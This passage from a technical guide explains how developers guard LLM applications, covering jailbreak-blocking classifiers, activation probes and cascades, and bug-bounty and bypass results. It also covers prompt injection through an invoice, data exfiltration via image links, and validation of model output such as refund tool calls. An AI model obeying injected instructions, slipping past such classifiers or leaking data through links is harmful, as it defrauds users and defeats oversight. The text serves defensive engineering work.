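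The second system was practical. It cut the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The rise in refusals amounts to about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 real conversations. It was larger for questions about chemistry. Almost all of the added cost came from processing prompts, which made up 97% of the text the classifiers processed. The average prompt had about 19,300 tokens and the average answer about 600.

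### Judging the prompt and response together

Both systems checked the prompt and the response separately, so the response classifier could miss harm that only the prompt revealed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges a response together with the prompt that produced it. It first assesses the prompt alone. Then, while the main model is generating its response, it assesses each new batch of tokens together with the prompt. It stores its computation for the prompt so that it doesn't have to repeat it for every batch.

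One team took a classifier built for prompts and had it check the whole exchange, without any special training. It used 50% more compute than the old design, in which a smaller model checked the responses, but it was harder to jailbreak. Paid testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the team's version of the old design, and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. An attack counted as high-risk if it got answers to at least six of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and each answer scored at least half as well as an unguarded model's on a list of expected details.

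### The arithmetic of a cascade

To reduce the cost, Cunningham and colleagues turned to a cascade, in which a cheap check covers all traffic and passes only suspicious cases to a costlier one. Their first classifier cost about a third as much to run as the second and escalated about 10% of the traffic. If one check by the second classifier costs 1, the average cost of an exchange is

first stage + escalated share × second stage = 1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43

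The first stage accounts for 0.33 of that 0.43, or 77%. Even reducing the second stage's share to zero would save less than a quarter of the total, so any large further saving has to come from the first stage.

The complete system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, but only part of that reduction came from the cascade. An updated second classifier and a more efficient set-up cut compute by a factor of three before the team added the first stage. The cascade therefore accounts for a further factor of about 1.8, less than the 2.3 that the formula gives.

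The second stage checks only the exchanges that the first stage flags, so it can correct a false alarm but not a miss. If the first stage flags 95% of jailbreaks and the second catches 95% of those, the two together catch only about 90%. The team therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known jailbreaks from its own tests, and relied on the second stage to clear the harmless exchanges.

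### Activation probes

The first stage can be almost free if it reuses work that the main model has already done. As an LLM processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads these numbers instead of the text. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

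z_t = W · ψ_t + b

p_t = σ(z_t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z_t))

Here ψ_t is the list of activations at token t, W holds the weights and b is a constant. The sum z_t is a logit, which σ converts into a score between 0 and 1. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, the probe needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with four billion parameters.

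A single odd token can produce a very high score, so Cunningham and colleagues average the logits over the last 16 tokens. Suppose 15 of them have a logit of −2 and one has a logit of 8. That token alone would score 0.9997 and stop the response, but the average logit is −1.4, which gives a harmless score of 0.20. In live use, the system keeps a running average instead, so it has to store only one number.

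The other difficulty is that each training label applies to a whole exchange, while the probe has to give a verdict at every token. A harmful answer may open with two harmless sentences. Ordinary training would push the probe to score those sentences as harmful too, although the same opening could just as well lead to a harmless answer. The team's solution is a weighted loss, where "loss" means the penalty that training tries to reduce:

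loss = Σ w_t × BCE(y, σ(z̄_t))

w_t = e^(z̄_t/τ) / Σ_s e^(z̄_s/τ)

In these formulas, z̄_t is the averaged logit, and y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is a penalty that grows as the probe gives the correct label a lower probability. The temperature τ controls how much more weight high scores get, and the team set it to 1.

For example, if an exchange has only two positions, with averaged logits of −3 and 2, their weights are 0.7% and 99.3%. If the exchange is harmful, scoring the first position as harmless adds almost no penalty, so the probe can learn to treat an innocent opening as innocent. If the exchange is harmless, nearly the whole penalty falls on the second position, which is a false alarm. This suits a live rail, where one false alarm is enough to cut off an answer.

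The team tested these choices on about 7,000 exchanges from testers whose work it had not used in training. Averaging and weighting each helped, and using both worked best. Reading every layer also worked better than reading only some, and about 1.4% of the attacks then succeeded. The probe did nearly as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, though it flagged more harmless scientific questions. Combining the probe with the classifier worked better than using either alone, because their mistakes overlapped less than those of two text classifiers.

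In the final system, the probe watches all traffic and escalates about 5.5% of it. For those exchanges, the system combines both logits:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

If the probe returns 2 and the classifier returns −3, the result is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, which gives a score of 0.44. The classifier's output can therefore outweigh a moderately high probe output, but not a very high one.

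With a first stage that uses almost no compute, the cascade formula predicts that average compute falls from 0.43 to about 0.055, close to the eightfold reduction the team reports. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* notes that Google DeepMind has also deployed cascades that start with a probe.

### Four systems and 21 vulnerabilities

Cunningham and colleagues compare all four designs, with compute measured relative to their version of the 2025 system.

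| System | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 test queries | Vulnerabilities and queries | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 13 in 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

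The figures in the compute column are the best supported. If the 2025 classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, 3.5% of that is about 0.8%, which is close to Anthropic's estimate of roughly 1% for the new system.

The refusal column shows a smaller improvement than Anthropic's announcement suggests. The company reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% figure comes from classifiers with a different constitution and different thresholds. Compared with the team's own version of the old design, the refusal rate fell by about a third. The final system also refuses slightly more often than the two before it. Its rate is still low, at 5 refusals in 10,000 exchanges, and the team measured it on a month of real traffic.

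The vulnerability counts are too small to rank the systems. At the old design's rate, testers would find about four vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries on average, but they would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Across the three newer systems combined, testers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, which is less than half the old rate and harder to explain by chance. Exchange classification probably makes a system harder to break, but these numbers don't show whether the probe made it harder still.

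The conditions also changed between tests. The old design protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two protected Claude Opus 4, and the last protected Claude Sonnet 4.5. Before testing the cascade, the team replaced four of the eight target questions, changed the rewards and gave testers sample questions with the marking scheme. The number of queries is also a rough measure of effort, since one person may send thousands of nearly identical messages and another may think for a day before sending ten. Skilled testers have got past some of these systems. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

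Counts of successful jailbreaks are unreliable. *JailMeter* (2026) ran eight grading methods on the same set of responses. One method recognised 98.6% of the successful jailbreaks (its recall), but only 29.1% of the responses it labelled successful were (its precision). The method from HarmBench, a widely used benchmark, had a recall of 81% and a precision of 53%. Sharma and colleagues say that the highest-scoring reports in the 2025 bounty mostly exploited weaknesses in the marking scheme, so that test may have overstated how much harmful detail people obtained.

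All the human testing covered weapons, where harmful questions differ fairly clearly from ordinary ones. An insurer trying to detect requests for coaching in fraud faces a harder problem, because honest and dishonest customers both ask what to put on a claim form. It can use the same method but has no reason to expect a refusal rate as low as 0.05%.

### Safety margins and new jailbreaks

A company testing its own network and a criminal breaking into somebody else's may send the same request. In describing Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic explains that the difference often lies in who is doing the work and with whose permission. A classifier can't determine that from the prompt, so Anthropic also blocks a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. According to Anthropic, the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average at launch. When they did, the application passed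 the request to a weaker model instead of refusing it.

Researchers at Amazon nevertheless reported a way past the safeguards within days, and the US government responded with export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model for nearly three weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor because much weaker models could find the same software flaws. But a White House adviser quoted in Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A retrained classifier now blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic expects people to find more jailbreaks and thinks a fully robust model is probably impossible.

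Outside counts suggest that the safeguards are improving. 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* reports how many jailbreaks from the bug-bounty firm's catalogue worked on each of three successive models: 130 on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The suspension cut the last test short, so 11 is a minimum. A catalogue of existing jailbreaks also favours newer models, whose developers have had time to train against them. By the release of Fable 5.1 later in the year, Anthropic had reduced false alarms below the launch level and found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

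"Critical" is the top of a five-level scale for jailbreaks that Anthropic is drafting with other companies. The scale scores a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. It is meant for cyberattacks, but the first criterion is also useful to the insurer. An attacker who talks the claims assistant into writing a rude poem or explaining how locks work gains nothing he couldn't get elsewhere. The insurer should first protect the functions that could give him something only its assistant can, such as another customer's address or an approved payment.

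### What an application developer can copy

A developer who uses a model through a provider's API normally can't read its activations, and so can't use the probe. Most of the other methods need only text.

The insurer can write its own constitution listing permitted and forbidden questions, and have an LLM generate examples of both for claims staff to check. It can then give the constitution to a guard model that reads written rules, or fine-tune a small classifier on the examples. Fine-tuning may be worth the trouble, because in the 2025 tests trained classifiers blocked more jailbreaks than a larger model that the team had only prompted, with fewer extra refusals and less compute.

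Checking the whole exchange is even easier, because many guard models already accept a prompt and a response together. A cascade could use a free moderation service as the first stage and a capable LLM as the second. If the service escalates 10% of the traffic, the insurer pays for LLM checks on only that 10%. The insurer should first check that the service flags nearly all the jailbreaks in the insurer's own test set, because any that the service misses never reach the LLM.

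The insurer can also detect adaptive users by how often each account is blocked. Cunningham and colleagues counted people as genuine testers in their bounty programme only if more than 5% of their queries were blocked, a threshold 100 times the refusal rate on ordinary traffic. An account that repeatedly triggers the detector is therefore easy to spot, even if each message is ambiguous. In the earlier example, a detector with 99% recall gave an attacker a 63% chance of success over 100 attempts. If the insurer suspends the chat after five blocks, his chance falls to about 5%. He could open new accounts, but that is harder with an insurer that verifies its customers than on a free chat site.

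Finally, the insurer should test the finished application, not just the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software can work as jailbreaks. For instance, if messages from the mobile app never reach the detector, it can't catch jailbreak attempts sent through the app.

Companies that run a model on their own servers can also train a probe. In 2025, Anthropic found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that Reflection AI built for Beam, its agent model, which uses tools to carry out tasks in several steps. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and, unlike a linear probe, carries a memory from one token to the next. The team connected it to vLLM and SGLang, two open-source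 programs for running LLMs. With 64 simultaneous users and an extra graphics processor for the probe, it slowed SGLang's output by only 0.6%.

For training, an LLM divided long agent sessions into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and labelled each chunk separately. This lets the probe learn that a user's request was harmful but the agent's refusal wasn't. The probe caught 93.1% of the harmful chunks in new sessions, compared with 72.7% for a general LLM that read the text. Part of that gap may exist because the same process labelled the training and test data, and only the probe could learn patterns in the labels from training. The team also allowed the detectors to flag up to 5% of harmless sessions. These sessions were deliberately difficult, but a coding assistant that interrupted one in twenty ordinary sessions would annoy its users.

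### Prompt injection and agents that act

None of this protects Whitfield from an instruction hidden in her plumber's invoice. The invoice, like every tool result, needs its own check before it is added to the prompt. Jailbreaks and prompt injection also need separate tests. In one report on a new model, Anthropic evaluates harmful requests in one chapter and prompt injection in another. The prompt injection chapter covers attackers who adapt and a live bounty.

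An injected instruction may not violate any content policy. For example, "Please use the new bank details below" appears in plenty of genuine invoices. It becomes an attack when the sender isn't entitled to change the details and the assistant obeys anyway. A detector can look for text that addresses an AI system or tries to override its instructions, but the wording alone doesn't show whether a supplier has really changed banks.

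Probes may help here too. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) describes a method for detecting malicious inputs before an agent acts on them. The application adds a 29-token request to classify the input as malicious or benign, and the probe reads the model's activations at the end of that request. The main model needs no retraining and doesn't have to process the input twice. The added request consistently improved detection on attack datasets that weren't used to train the probe. With the open-weight Llama and Gemma models, naming the real categories instead of using meaningless labels also helped the probe catch more attacks at a low false-positive rate.

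Detection alone is a weak defence for an agent that can act, because an attack it misses can cause a payment before anyone has read anything. With a chatbot, a person reads the bad answer and may ignore it. Attackers can also keep trying. If a detector has an independent 95% chance of catching each malicious invoice, someone who sends 20 has a 64% chance of getting at least one past it. Raising the detector's sensitivity would delay more genuine invoices without removing the problem.

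The insurer should therefore assume that an injection will sometimes succeed and limit what the model can do afterwards. Ordinary code can block payments to anyone who isn't already on the claim, and can send any change of bank details to a member of staff, who rings the plumber on a number from the insurer's own records. The assistant that reads invoices doesn't need access to other customers' files. These limits work even when an injection succeeds, so the detector only has to reduce how often the insurer relies on them.

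## Validating the model's output before anything uses it

Applications should treat a model's output as untrusted data, even when the user's message has passed the input rails. A model can make a mistake on an honest request, and instructions hidden in a document it reads can change what it writes. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* advises developers to treat the model like any other user and to validate whatever it sends to the application's functions.

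Suppose the insurer also sells leak alarms by post. Dana Whitfield bought two at £35 each. One was faulty, so the insurer refunded £35. Now the second has failed too, and she asks for her money back. The model should request a refund of 3,500 pence, but it writes this tool call:

```
{"action": "refund", "order_id": "LA-3071",
 "amount_pence": 35000, "reason": "second alarm faulty"}
```

The call is in JSON, a text format that pairs field names with values so that programs can read them. The format is perfect, and the call would pay Whitfield £350 for a £35 alarm. The insurer needs five checks, in this order:

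| Check | Question | A failure it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | Can a program read the output? | The closing brace is missing |
| Schema | Does it have the right fields and types? | The amount is the text "£35" |
| Values | Do the values agree with the records? | The refund is larger than the order |
| Destination | Is the text safe for the system that receives it? | The reason contains code that a web page would run |
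| Sources | Do the supplied documents support the claims? | The reply promises the money by Friday, but the terms say ten working days |

The checks that take the least compute come first, and later checks often depend on their results. For example, code can't compare the amount with the order until it has parsed the amount. A reply in ordinary prose has no fields, so usually only the last two checks apply.

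### Parsing and the schema

Parsing fails if the model leaves off a brace or adds a sentence before the JSON. If parsing succeeds, a validator checks the output against the schema, the formal description of what the output may contain. The refund schema could require these four fields and no others, allow only certain actions, and limit the amount to a whole number from 1 to 100,000. The £350 refund passes because 35,000 pence is within that range, and it would be a reasonable amount for a bigger order.

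Python developers often write the schema as a class in Pydantic, a validation library. By default, Pydantic converts some values instead of rejecting them, so the text "3500" becomes the number 3,500. This is convenient for a quantity but risky for a payment. Pydantic's strict mode turns this conversion off.

The application should pass on the parsed object rather than the model's original text. If the text gives a payment amount twice, one program may read the first value and another the last. The validator could then approve 3,500 while the payment system pays 35,000.

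### Constrained decoding

A validator finds a bad format after the model has written it. Constrained decoding prevents it by limiting which tokens the model can write next. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, set out the basic loop:

1. Before the model starts, an engine turns the schema into rules about which text can follow which.
2. At each step, the model scores every token in its vocabulary as usual.
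3. The engine builds a mask, a list with a 1 for each token that could continue a valid output and a 0 for every other token.
4. The mask removes the forbidden tokens, and the probabilities of the rest are scaled up to total 1.
5. The application picks one of the remaining tokens, adds it to the output and updates the engine's position in the rules.
6. The loop repeats until the model picks the token that ends the output, which the mask permits only when the object is complete.

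For a permitted token s, the new probability is

P_constrained(s) = P(s) / Z

where Z is the total probability of all permitted tokens. Suppose the model has just written the field name "amount_pence" and gives these invented probabilities, with each number as a single token:

| Next token | Before the mask | Permitted | After the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quotation mark, to begin "£35" | 0.50 | No | 0 |
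| null (no value) | 0.10 | No | 0 |
| 3500 | 0.36 | Yes | 0.90 |
| 35000 | 0.04 | Yes | 0.10 |

Here Z is 0.40. The mask has removed every badly formatted answer and made the right amount much more likely. It has also raised the chance of the £350 refund from 4% to 10%, because the schema permits both amounts.

Weak models gain a lot from having their output constrained to a schema. *XGrammar-2* (2026), which describes a new version of one constraint engine, reports a test of four Llama models on tool calls. Without constraints, 22–67% of calls fitted the schema, depending on the model. With constraints, all of them did, and the share of correct calls rose from 6–59% to 33–86%, so even the best model still got about one call in seven wrong.

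Checking the output after generation works with any model and can use information outside the schema, such as the insurer's order records. But by the time a check rejects an output, the insurer has already paid for it. Constrained decoding avoids that waste but needs access to the model's token probabilities, so the developer must either run the model or use a provider's structured-output setting.

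A constraint can also hide a problem. If Whitfield has two open orders and doesn't say which she means, a schema that permits only refunds forces the model to pick one. The schema should include an action such as "ask_customer". *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) describes two failures of this kind. One task needed a web search and an email, but the schema required only one call, so a small model left out the email and still passed. Another model made both calls, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

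### How many schemas each engine supports

Schemas are usually written in JSON Schema, which has dozens of features, and engines support different subsets of them. Geng and colleagues tested six engines on about 10,000 real schemas. The table shows the share of schemas that each engine accepted and then followed in its output.

| Engine | Function calls | GitHub, easy | GitHub, medium | GitHub, hard |
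|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompt only | 90% | 65% | 38% | 13% |
| Guidance | 96% | 86% | 69% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 95% | 75% | 57% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 93% | 79% | 52% | 28% |
| Outlines | 95% | 59% | 29% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 29% | 12% | 9% |

OpenAI's row isn't directly comparable to the others because it used a different model. Its figures are low mostly because OpenAI rejected schemas. When it accepted one, the output complied 92–100% of the time. XGrammar accepted 69% of the hard schemas, but the output complied for only 41% of those. Rejection is the better failure for a developer because it shows up on the first test, whereas an unenforced rule may go unnoticed until a customer triggers it.

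There is good reason to run an ordinary validator after constrained decoding. In the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories of features, XGrammar let through invalid output in 38 categories and Guidance in one. Most of the team that ran the tests worked at Microsoft, which develops Guidance, so a rival might have chosen other tests, and the results are nearly two years old. More recently, *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 complied with the schema in 98.8% of 2,761 cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 98.3%, using their providers' own structured-output modes.

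The refund schema needs only the features in the first column, where every engine did well. Teams with complicated schemas can often simplify them, for instance by splitting one large object across two calls.

Speed also depends on the engine. Geng and colleagues measured about 15 ms per token for an unconstrained model on function calls, 30 ms with Outlines and 6 ms with Guidance, which skips the model wherever the schema allows only one continuation. Outlines also took about 3.5 seconds to prepare each schema. Chavan more recently reported preparation times of 2.0–4.9 seconds on average for Outlines and 4–8 ms for XGrammar. An application that always uses the same schema prepares it only once, but one that builds a new schema for each customer would add this delay to every request.

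### Whether a forced format harms reasoning

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that models reason worse when they have to answer in a fixed format, which started a long argument. Across the five models they tested, stricter formats generally led to larger drops in performance on maths and logic puzzles. On classification tasks, JSON mode did as well as free text or better, perhaps because it narrowed the possible answers.

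Some of the losses had simple causes. In one puzzle, GPT-3.5 Turbo's JSON mode always put the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning couldn't affect it. Claude 3 Haiku's score on school maths problems fell from 87% to 23% when the prompt specified a schema instead of asking for any JSON. But 60% of its JSON answers to those problems failed to parse, so broken syntax may have caused much of that drop.

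The best-known reply is *Say What You Mean* by Kurt of .txt, the company behind Outlines. Kurt pointed out that the study had used different prompts for free and structured answers, and that one structured prompt mentioned neither JSON nor the fields to fill in. With better prompts, Llama 3 8B scored slightly higher with a forced format than without one on all three tasks: 78% against 77%, 77% against 73%, and 44% against 41%. The second gap is six questions out of 150. These results are evidence against a large loss from forcing a format, but only weak evidence of a gain. Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, agreed that the original study had major flaws but concluded that structured outputs can still hurt performance.

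*The Format Tax* (2026) tried to separate the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it, across 72 combinations of model, task and format. Of the 39 combinations with a significant effect, 36 showed it when the prompt only asked for the format, and 15 involved enforcement. Most closed models lost little or nothing, according to a summary of that work in *Capacity, Not Format* (2026).

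Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Constrained Decoding*, using eleven open models. When the prompt and expected format stayed the same, enforcing the format maintained or improved accuracy. They also use the formula above to prove that enforcement can't lower the probability of the right answer if the mask permits all of its tokens, because each step divides the next token's probability by a Z of at most 1. The proof is sound but narrow, since it holds the model's reasoning fixed and counts a correct answer in the wrong format as an error.

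In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (November 2026), the effect of asking for JSON ranged from a 3.4-point loss in accuracy to a 5.7-point gain. Enforcing the format then lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. Geng and colleagues, however, had found that every engine they tried slightly improved the same Llama model's maths. The prompt, task and engine evidently matter a great deal, but nobody has shown which of them explains the contradiction.

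A model's size doesn't reliably predict whether constraining its output to a format will make it less accurate. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that models below three billion parameters are most at risk, because keeping to the format uses up capacity they need for the problem. But *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) reports that constraints cut the first-attempt accuracy of Hermes-4-405B, a very large model, from 92.5% to 35.0%, while raising a weaker model's from 0% to 75%.

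There is much more agreement about the remedy, which is to let the model reason in ordinary text and constrain only the final answer. Nguyen and colleagues compared this with reasoning inside a JSON field, using a puzzle about joining the last letters of names. Of the six models with reported results for both methods, five did better when they reasoned in ordinary text. Qwen3.5-9B scored 91.6% that way and 77% when it reasoned inside the JSON field. Formatting the answer in a separate call nearly doubles the number of tokens, but switching the constraint on partway through a single response added fewer than 15.

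Requiring JSON output is unlikely to cause an insurer much trouble if the model only copies an order number and a reason into a form. If the model must work out how much of a claim the policy covers, the team should run a few hundred old claims with and without the JSON requirement before deciding whether to use it.

### Checking values against the records

The mistaken refund has passed both format checks. Ordinary code can stop it with a business rule, a condition that comes from how the company works:

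```
allow the refund only if
    order.customer_id == logged_in_customer_id
    and 0 < amount_pence
    and amount_pence <= order.paid_pence - order.refunded_pence
```

Whitfield paid 7,000 pence (£70) and has already received 3,500, so the refund limit is 3,500 and the request for 35,000 fails. A simpler rule that compared the refund with the order total would also reject this request, but it would allow a refund of £70, and the insurer would lose £35.

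The first line stops the model from refunding somebody else's order. All the other figures must come from the insurer's database. If the rule used an order total from the tool call, the code would be comparing one model-generated value with another. The check and the payment also have to happen in one database transaction, or two simultaneous requests could both pass before either refund is recorded.

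The rule can't check whether the alarm is faulty, and it would allow a refund of £3.50. The insurer could prevent that mistake by having the model name the item and code look up its price. Alternatively, the application could build a schema for each request that lists only Whitfield's own orders and caps the amount at 3,500. Nguyen and colleagues found that limiting answers to plausible values raised accuracy by up to 17.4%. The rule should stay in the payment code either way, since other parts of the application may call the same function.

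*When JSON Is Not Enough* (Li, 2026) measured how often valid JSON describes the wrong transaction. Four open models turned 300 restaurant orders into JSON, first with the schema only in the prompt, then with the provider's strict schema mode also turned on.

| Model | Fits the schema: prompt only / strict | Correct order: prompt only / strict | Unsafe order accepted: prompt only / strict |
|---|---|---|---|
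| GPT-OSS 120B | 100% / 100% | 83.0% / 81.3% | 0.3% / 0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100% / 100% | 31.3% / 30.7% | 15.0% / 14.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.7% / 100% | 31.7% / 36.0% | 13.3% / 8.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91.7% / 100% | 0% / 2.0% | 45.0% / 41.7% |

"Unsafe" means the model accepted an order it should have refused or queried. For example, one customer asked for no dairy and then for cheese sauce on the fries, and Qwen3-30B accepted the order in valid JSON. The scoring is harsh, because a missing default size makes the whole order wrong, and these aren't the best models of 2026. But a strict schema barely changed the share of correct orders for the two models that already produced valid JSON.

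Stronger models have the same gap. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting facts from documents and transcripts. GPT-5.4, the top model overall, matched the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values were correct and only 46.9% of its answers were entirely correct. Some of the errors come from exact matching, which counts "United States" as wrong when the expected value is "American", and most models ran with reasoning turned off. An insurer that uses a model to copy figures from invoices should still expect some wrong values in correctly formatted output, and check that the lines add up to the total.

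### Making text safe for the system that receives it

Text can be valid, true and still dangerous to the program that receives it. OWASP's guidance covers several destinations, and each needs its own defence:

| Destination | What can go wrong | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | The browser runs the text as code | Encode special characters for HTML |
| Database | The text changes the query | Parameterised queries |
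| Shell, which runs typed commands | The server runs an extra command | Call a fixed program with separate arguments, without a shell |
| File name | The application opens a file outside its folder | Let code choose the name |
| Email template | A script or misleading link reaches the reader | Escape the text and restrict links |

Escaping, or encoding, means rewriting special characters so that the receiving program displays them instead of acting on them. In HTML, "<" becomes "&lt;". Without this, a browser would treat "<size unknown>" in an ordinary note such as "pipe <size unknown>" as a tag and hide it, so escaping prevents mistakes as well as attacks.

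The surname O'Brien causes a similar problem in SQL, the database query language, because an apostrophe marks the end of a piece of text. A parameterised query sends the command and the name separately, so the database can't read any part of the name as a command. The application should escape text at the point of use, because if it stores an HTML-encoded name, the customer may get a letter addressed to "O&#39;Brien".

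Parameters protect against harmful values in a query, but not against a harmful query that the model wrote itself. OWASP gives the example of a chat feature that turns a user's request into SQL and deletes every table. The insurer can avoid this by letting the model choose from a list of prepared queries and supply only the values. If staff need to ask free-form questions, the database account should have read-only access, limited to the tables those staff may see.

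Links in the model's output need a check even if nobody clicks on them. Many chat windows load images automatically, and an image's address can carry data to whoever runs the server. An injected instruction could make the model put part of the user's conversation in such an address. The application should load images only from approved servers and turn unknown links into plain text. A content security policy, which tells the browser where a page may load things from, adds protection if the application's checks have a bug.

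OWASP's 2026 list explicitly covers these automatic downloads, as well as terminals that act on control codes hidden in text. But improper output handling fell from fifth place to tenth, which Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) attributes to other risks becoming more urgent, not to this one shrinking.

Secrets are easiest to protect if the model never receives them. For example, application code can add a payment system's password when it runs the tool call, after the model has finished. The application can also search each output for its own live keys before displaying or logging it, alongside the output rails that check for personal data and harmful content. Models sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist, and an attacker can publish malware under an invented name, so a coding assistant should install packages only from an approved list.

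### What to do when a check fails

When an output fails validation, the application can repair it, ask the model again, fall back to something simpler or hand the case to a person. The right choice depends on which check failed.

| Failure | Response |
|---|---|
| Extra text around otherwise valid JSON | Repair it with code |
| A missing field or wrong type | Ask again once, with the validator's error message |
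| A second format failure | Show Whitfield an ordinary refund form |
| A refund above the limit | Pay nothing and send the case to staff |
| An unsupported claim in a reply | Quote the policy clause instead |

Repairs should change the format and never guess at a value. For example, it is safe to remove a sentence before the opening brace, but not to turn the text "35" into an amount, because it could mean pounds or pence.

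Asking again costs little if failures are rare. Suppose 96% of outputs are valid at the first attempt and the application retries each failure once. If the attempts are independent, the share that still fails is

0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016, or 0.16%

If 4% of outputs fail validation and each attempt is independent, retrying once leaves 160 failures in 100,000 requests, for only 4% more calls. But the attempts often aren't independent. Suppose 3% of requests fail every time, perhaps because the schema can't express what the customer wants, and the rest fail about 1% of the time by chance. The first attempt still succeeds 96% of the time, but after a retry 3.01% of requests still fail, nearly 19 times as many as if the attempts were independent.

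If f is a request's own chance of failing, the share left after one identical retry is the average of f², which can be split up as

average of f² = (average of f)² + variance of f

The first term is the 0.16%, and the variance is zero only if every request is equally likely to fail, so 0.16% is the lowest failure rate that simply repeating the request could achieve. Chavan ran small models on the same tasks three times at each of three temperatures (settings for how random the output is) and found that failures persisted. The insurer should therefore count how often second attempts succeed. In the example above, only a quarter of them do, and a third attempt would achieve almost nothing.

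Showing the model the error message can make its second attempt better than its first. When Tam and colleagues asked Claude 3 Haiku to reformat answers that had failed to parse, scores improved for two structured formats, JSON and YAML. A case study on the JSON Schema website criticises retries as expensive, slow and never certain to succeed. The case study is about .txt, a company that sells constrained decoding as the alternative, but the criticism is fair when the same requests keep failing.

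Retries work much better for format errors than for broken business rules. If the error message gives the £35 refund limit, the model can return that amount and pass the check whether or not Whitfield is owed anything. Li advises that applications refuse to act when a check fails, and ask the customer about safety-critical fields instead of repairing them automatically. Retrying the payment itself could refund the customer twice, because the money may already have gone when the payment system times out. Each refund therefore needs a unique reference so that the system can ignore a repeat.

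Validator libraries handle much of this routine work. Instructor returns a model's answer as a Pydantic object and can send validation errors back to the model for another attempt. Guardrails AI, which is separate from OpenAI's Guardrails library, lets developers attach an action to each validator, such as asking the model again, applying a fix, removing the value or raising an error. Neither library includes the insurer's refund rule. Automatic fixes should stay off for any field used to move money.

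### Checking claims against the sources

Suppose the assistant tells Whitfield: "Your policy covers burst pipes. You pay the first £250, and we'll settle the claim within five days." The clause the application supplied sets her share at £350 and doesn't mention a deadline. The £250 contradicts the clause, and the five-day deadline has no basis in it. Both are failures of grounding, which *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) defines as whether the supplied evidence supports a statement. A grounded statement can still be false if the clause is out of date or the application retrieved the wrong one.

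*Grounding Probes* (2026) reports that 9.3% of GPT-4's answers in RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which people marked unsupported passages, had at least one such passage. For some weaker models, the figure exceeded 50%. Newer models probably do better, but unsupported passages can still occur whenever a model summarises a document.

Comparing values takes the least computation of any check. Code extracts every amount, date and name from the answer and looks for it in the source. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes a version that combines exact matches, approximate matches and arithmetic between fields into one score. Approximate matching helps with names but can accept a wrong amount of money, because £250 and £350 differ by a single character. Despite the paper's title, checking values can't eliminate hallucinations, because it misses promises that contain no values,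 such as "we'll pay for everything".

Other methods check meaning. A trained classifier or a second LLM can compare the answer with the clause and mark unsupported sentences. Sampling methods generate several answers and measure how much they disagree, which takes five to ten times as much compute as generating one. *Grounding Probes* instead uses an activation probe on a second model, which processes the finished answer in a single forward pass. The probe works even if the insurer can't access the internals of the model that wrote the answer. Averaging the probe's score with a trained detector's score gave better results than the detector alone.

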